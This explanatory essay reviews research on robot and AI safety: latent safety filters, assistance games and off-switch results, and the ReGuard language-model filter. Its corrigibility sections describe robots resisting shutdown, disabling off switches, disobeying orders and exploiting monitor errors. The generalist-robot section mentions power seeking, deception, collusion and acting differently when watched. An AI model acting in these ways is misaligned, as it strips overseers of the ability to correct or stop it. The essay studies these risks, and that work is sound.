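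A world model can fail badly outside its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a simulated car heading into a forbidden region that no car entered in the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the safety filter detected no danger. Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as hazards in themselves.

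To measure unfamiliarity, UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state:

uncertainty = entropy of the networks' combined prediction − average entropy of their separate predictions

If the outcome is random, the networks should all predict a similar spread of outcomes, and the difference between them is small. If each network is sure of a different outcome, the difference is large, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine which prediction is right. The researchers set the alarm threshold using trajectories held out of training. This limits how often the robot will mistake a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it will miss an unfamiliar one.

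In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter supervised the same controller from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
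| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that guarded only against failures in its training data, but it overrode about five times as many actions. The variant in the last row failed slightly less often but left many more tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 runs, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, UNISafe had a lower failure rate than the earlier filter.

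UNISafe partly answers the objection about timing, because the robot checks imagined futures for unfamiliarity before it acts, whereas β changes only after a person has moved. However, the method assumes that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation, and someone walking into the scene could easily be both. The check could also miss a prediction that is familiar but wrong.

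Checking for unfamiliar predictions also won't reliably reveal a hazard that the sensors miss. For example, a pan may look the same to an ordinary camera whether it is cold or dangerously hot. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, show that robots can behave unsafely when the latent state leaves out information that determines whether a failure occurs. They say a central assumption of safe control with world models is that the latent state includes this information, whether the robot learns its fallback behaviour or uses a form of shielding with a fallback that designers prepared.

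Even when a hazard is in the camera's view, the world model may not preserve it well. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that let through the same share of hazards. One used a separate latent state of 20 numbers, trained only on safety labels. At the main setting, it blocked about half as many safe actions as filters that used the planner's latent state or one trained jointly for planning and safety. In those two latent states, almost every safe movement fell into the same small region as a dangerous one, which made it hard for a filter to block one without blocking the other.

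## How her view compares with value learning in AI alignment

A robot arm that updates its objective after a person pushes it is doing value learning on a small scale. It infers what the person wants from their actions, so a designer doesn't have to write it down. AI alignment researchers have long argued about whether value learning could also keep far more capable machines under human control. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) cite Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading advocate of the idea, in *Human-AI Safety*, but they base their own case on control theory. Any comparison between Bajcsy's robots and Russell's argument is therefore an inference from the two bodies of work.

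### Doubt as a reason to obey

Russell's approach is called assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a robot whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it does not know and must learn from human behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, explains why such a robot would let people switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. A rational person does so only when the action would make her worse off, so by waiting the robot avoids harmful actions without giving up helpful ones.

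Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for her to decide is worth 6 if she always decides correctly, and 5 if she decides wrongly 10% of the time. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5 with the same 10% error rate, so the robot goes ahead without her. With these values, waiting is better only when her error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its chance of being wrong.

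*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an uncertain robot with another source of the same information may still prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and others that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown.

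The harder objection is that the truth may not be among the possibilities the robot considers. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and other collaborators of Russell's studied this early on in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They simulated a robot that infers a person's objective from her orders and disobeys when it calculates that another action would serve her better. When the robot's model had the right features, disobeying helped, because people sometimes give poor orders. When the model lacked some of them, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm.

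Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. If three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the robot's features, no choice of weights makes the middle action the single best, so an order to take it suggests that the person cares about something else. In their simulation, the robot obeyed its first ten orders. For each one, it checked whether the weights that best fitted the order would have led it to the same action. Unless they nearly always did, it kept obeying. The robot did better with this test than without it when features were missing, and only slightly worse when none were.

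The test resembles the situational confidence of Bobu and colleagues, and Dragan worked on both. But this robot decides once, after a trial period, whereas the arm judges each push. This robot also falls back on obedience, unlike the arm. Obedience makes sense when someone gives orders, but a pedestrian gives none, and a push does not tell the arm what to do on its next task.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a robot's uncertainty gives no protection when all its hypotheses contain the same mistake. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a programming error flips the sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It is still unsure about θ, but the risky action now looks better either way,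 so no order, even to shut down, gives it a reason to stop. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, more than the robot can ever gain for her.

Carey also found a case that the trial period would miss. If a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot will predict the person's orders perfectly and then carry out the bad one. Model confidence has the same weakness because it, too, can only use the distinctions that the model makes. For example, the arm had high confidence in its model when it wrongly inferred that people were protecting a laptop.

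### When a wrong human model does little harm

Some errors in a robot's model of people are much worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing from. For example, someone buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice the cheap ones, and the robot infers that she likes the packaging.

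In simulations on small grids, the worst results came when the robot wrongly thought the person could have taken the best route and also overlooked some of her bad routes. Her least bad option could then look like the worst one available, and the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 and about zero for the two most similar kinds of error. The researchers also proved that errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from her actual options as from those the robot assumes she has, and the robot is as likely to add options as to leave them out.

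Freedman and colleagues say that a robot should switch to a safe baseline when it sees a person make a choice that its model rules out. This is close to Bajcsy's position, although β also covers choices that the model allows but explains badly. Freedman and colleagues also suggest erring towards a large set of options, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. But a larger set would rule out fewer choices, so the robot would have fewer chances to detect that its model was wrong.

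Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a human model has to be. They first showed that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead the robot to infer an objective very far from the person's true one. They constructed this case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

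Their second result limits the damage under stronger conditions:

expected squared error in the objective ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action peaks as the objective's parameters vary. The bound requires the logarithm of that probability to be strongly concave in those parameters, for both the model and the real person. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

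Even when the condition holds, a small c can make the bound useless. With a model error of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 if c is 0.5. If c is 0.01, the limit rises to 2, which rules out nothing for a weight between 0 and 1.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on a moon-landing game, using a policy trained to imitate ten people. The robot's estimate of the objective improved steadily as its human model came closer to that policy, which is encouraging for work on better human models. But the theorem assumes that the true objective is in the robot's hypothesis space and that the data identify it uniquely, so it doesn't apply when the objective depends on a feature that the designers left out. The researchers warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophic errors.

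Value learning researchers can reply by making the hypothesis space enormous. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helps people in the video game Minecraft while considering more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That answers the complaint that assistance games cannot scale, but it is easier to describe every possible goal in a game than in a kitchen. A larger space also leaves some goals hard to tell apart. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if the same action is best for two goals, seeing a person take it may not reveal which goal she has, however rational the robot assumes she is. If that action is the only best one for both goals and the robot starts out considering them equally likely, it still gives each a 50% probability afterward.

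Russell's argument holds up well when the machine's hypotheses include the truth and its model of human error is roughly accurate. Bajcsy's check adds some protection when the hypotheses leave out the truth, if the mismatch shows in people's behavior.

### Values and needs

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a high-stakes AI system has to understand people's needs as well as their values. The system tries to maximise an objective based on those values, but it must treat needs as hard constraints and satisfy them at all times, because violating one could do unacceptable and often irreparable damage. If avoiding injury were a term in the objective instead, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

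Their main example is a child who is home alone and asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. If the chatbot says "Take a bowl," the child may pick a metal one and put it in the microwave. A safe chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start. Checking each message for harmful content would miss this danger because it depends on what the child does next.

Bajcsy and Fisac treat the conversation as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who controls the person's behaviour:

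V(z₀) = max over AI policies, min over allowable human policies, of the lowest ℓ(zₜ) at any time t

zₜ is the AI's internal state, such as a language model's encoding of the conversation so far. The margin ℓ measures how far that state is from failure and is negative once a failure has occurred. The AI tries to keep the lowest margin as high as possible, while the opponent tries to reduce it. If V is at least zero, the AI has some way to keep the person safe whatever she does within the allowed range. The states where V is negative form a backward reachable tube in a learned representation.

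A safety filter based on this game overrides any action that would make V negative. It would need to correct "take a bowl" only if the child might start the microwave before reading another message, because otherwise the chatbot could still warn the child later.

Others have proposed separating safety from the main objective. Carey wanted a small, verified module that could shut a system down even if the system's objective was wrong. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several goals in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. According to *The Oversight Game*, this approach provably meets formal criteria for accepting correction without requiring the AI to be uncertain about human preferences.

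But the AI still has to work out what people need. Bajcsy and Fisac describe four sources: rules set by designers, common sense learned from data, direct feedback such as a user mentioning an allergy, and needs that the AI infers from someone's behaviour. Inferring needs from behaviour is value learning, with all its problems. Their theorem guarantees only that the system stays out of states the AI itself counts as failures. They acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the psychological harm done by a racist remark. If the AI doesn't count that harm as a failure, the filter can work perfectly and still let the remark through.

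They offer anecdotal evidence that common sense can fill part of the gap. When they showed GPT-4 the popcorn conversation and asked whether the user might have come to harm, it replied that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. But answering a direct question about danger is easier than identifying the hazard while helping to make popcorn.

Separating needs from values is still worthwhile. A designer can list a few serious harms without specifying everything a person wants, and can test that list separately. This narrows the specification problem, but the filter cannot account for an unlisted need, just as the robot arm cannot account for an unlisted feature.

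Carey's work also raises a difficulty for separate safety mechanisms. In one version of the example, the programmers hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders, but the faulty robot took a route where nobody could give one. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem covers any task policy, but it assumes that the monitor judges safety correctly. A capable AI that learned where a real monitor makes mistakes could exploit them.

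### Which human behaviour to plan for

Bajcsy and Fisac say that an AI should be able to maintain safety for "any conceivable human behavior", because it will always be uncertain about what the person is thinking. But their formula covers only "allowable" behaviour, and designers choose what counts as allowable. They can include every possible action or exclude reckless ones, such as someone doing something she knows will hurt her.

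The filter has to leave out some of the actions a person could take. A car can often brake whatever a pedestrian does, but a chatbot cannot physically stop a child who ignores its advice. If the filter allowed for every human action, V would be negative in many ordinary conversations, and the filter would have no safe reply to offer.

This is compatible with Bajcsy's earlier idea of hedging based on confidence, because the allowable set depends on the AI's current internal state and so could widen as confidence in a human model falls. Bajcsy and Fisac cite the 2022 driving filter as one example of how to choose such limits. Within the set, the AI prepares for the worst behaviour, however unlikely.

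They stress that their model is a worst-case model, not a statistically calibrated one, whose probabilities would match how often things happen. The paper's broader impact statement gives two reasons to welcome this. A filter that does not need to know which response is most likely is harder to turn into a tool for manipulation. It also protects people whose behaviour is rare in the training data.

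Both reasons are good, but deciding which behaviours belong in the set still involves judging probabilities. To exclude reckless behaviour, the AI has to judge what the person knows. It might assume that the child knows not to put metal in a microwave, and so never prepare for the mistake she is about to make. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that learned systems will probably offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which don't rule out very rare but disastrous events.

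### Safety filters for language models

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind, ReGuard, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, and presented it at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. Bajcsy and Fisac jointly supervised the work. Most guardrails for language models only block bad outputs, but refusing to steer a moving car can itself cause a crash. ReGuard learns both to detect danger and to recover from it. It is a small language model, with about a billion parameters, trained on the outcomes of simulated actions.

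In the first test, a language model steered a car past two obstacles using only text descriptions. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting and 31.7% for GPT-4o. A controller with access to the car's exact state succeeded in 85.2%. Newer general models might do much better than these two. ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions that turned out to be unsafe, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

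Detection and recovery need to fit together, as a further comparison shows. The team trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, then paired it with a good recovery policy. This hardly improved the success rate, because the warning often came when a crash was already unavoidable.

In the second test, a shopping agent had to keep a cart under $50 while removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o. The small model it was built from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence of improvement.

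The third test is closest to the popcorn example, because ReGuard could only give advice. Another language model played the driver, either with no special instructions or with instructions to follow only advice that seemed urgent. The researchers told ReGuard which way the car should steer, so it only had to persuade the driver.

| Simulated driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failure alone | Failure with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
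|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The advice helped, but more than half of the runs with the stubborn driver still failed. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the safe action in capital letters. This is useful here, but it is also a mild form of the influence over users that Bajcsy and Fisac worried about in 2024.

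These experiments support judging a language model's actions by their later consequences. They do not test the worst-case human model, because the simulated driver was a fixed language model and ReGuard's training did not search for the most dangerous response. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They also note that their method needs a reliable simulator of safety outcomes, which many tasks lack.

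### Safety for generalist robots

Bajcsy's most recent statement of her position is *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, a September 2026 paper by Sinha, Dixit and colleagues on robots that could cook, clean and make repairs. Bajcsy is the last and corresponding author. She and her co-authors reject the idea that developers can first build a capable robot and then make it safe. They want safety to guide the choice of data, model design, training, testing and hardware. They would still use filters, but as a final layer. A filter may need as broad an understanding of safety as the robot itself, so it could easily miss a hazard that the robot fails to recognise.

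A robot's hardware also limits what it can do. Without a sense of smell, it cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it, however well it has learned what people want.

The paper counts misalignment as a robot risk, along with deliberate misuse and hazards that depend on context. A robot may plan something people would object to, or carry out a good plan badly, for example by crushing a bag of chips while picking it up. Its actions may also not match its stated reasoning.

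Sinha and colleagues also include power seeking, deception and collusion. A robot with difficult tasks might try to upgrade its computer, and they cite Russell for the point that even a robot with harmless goals has a reason to stay switched on. A robot might also behave differently when people are watching. These arguments are about future robots and are supported partly by research on language models. They extend Bajcsy's work well beyond the arm that misread a push, because a deceptive robot might understand perfectly well what people want.

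In her August 2026 talk at Georgia Tech, Bajcsy said her group combines modern machine learning models with definitions of safety from classical control theory. She gave everyday examples, such as a robot knowing that overheated items can burn or melt, and said that designing robots with such a nuanced understanding is an open challenge.

A robot also needs to detect unfamiliar situations, and Sinha and colleagues think "unfamiliar" is becoming harder to define. For the Jenga-playing arm, researchers can say fairly clearly what counts as unfamiliar. For a model trained on much of the internet, they often can't inspect the training data, and it is unclear what would fall outside it. Comparing several networks, as UNISafe does, takes too much computation at that scale. Sinha and colleagues call for more work on methods such as conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a warning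 threshold and doesn't require the original training data. But its standard guarantee assumes that new situations resemble those examples.
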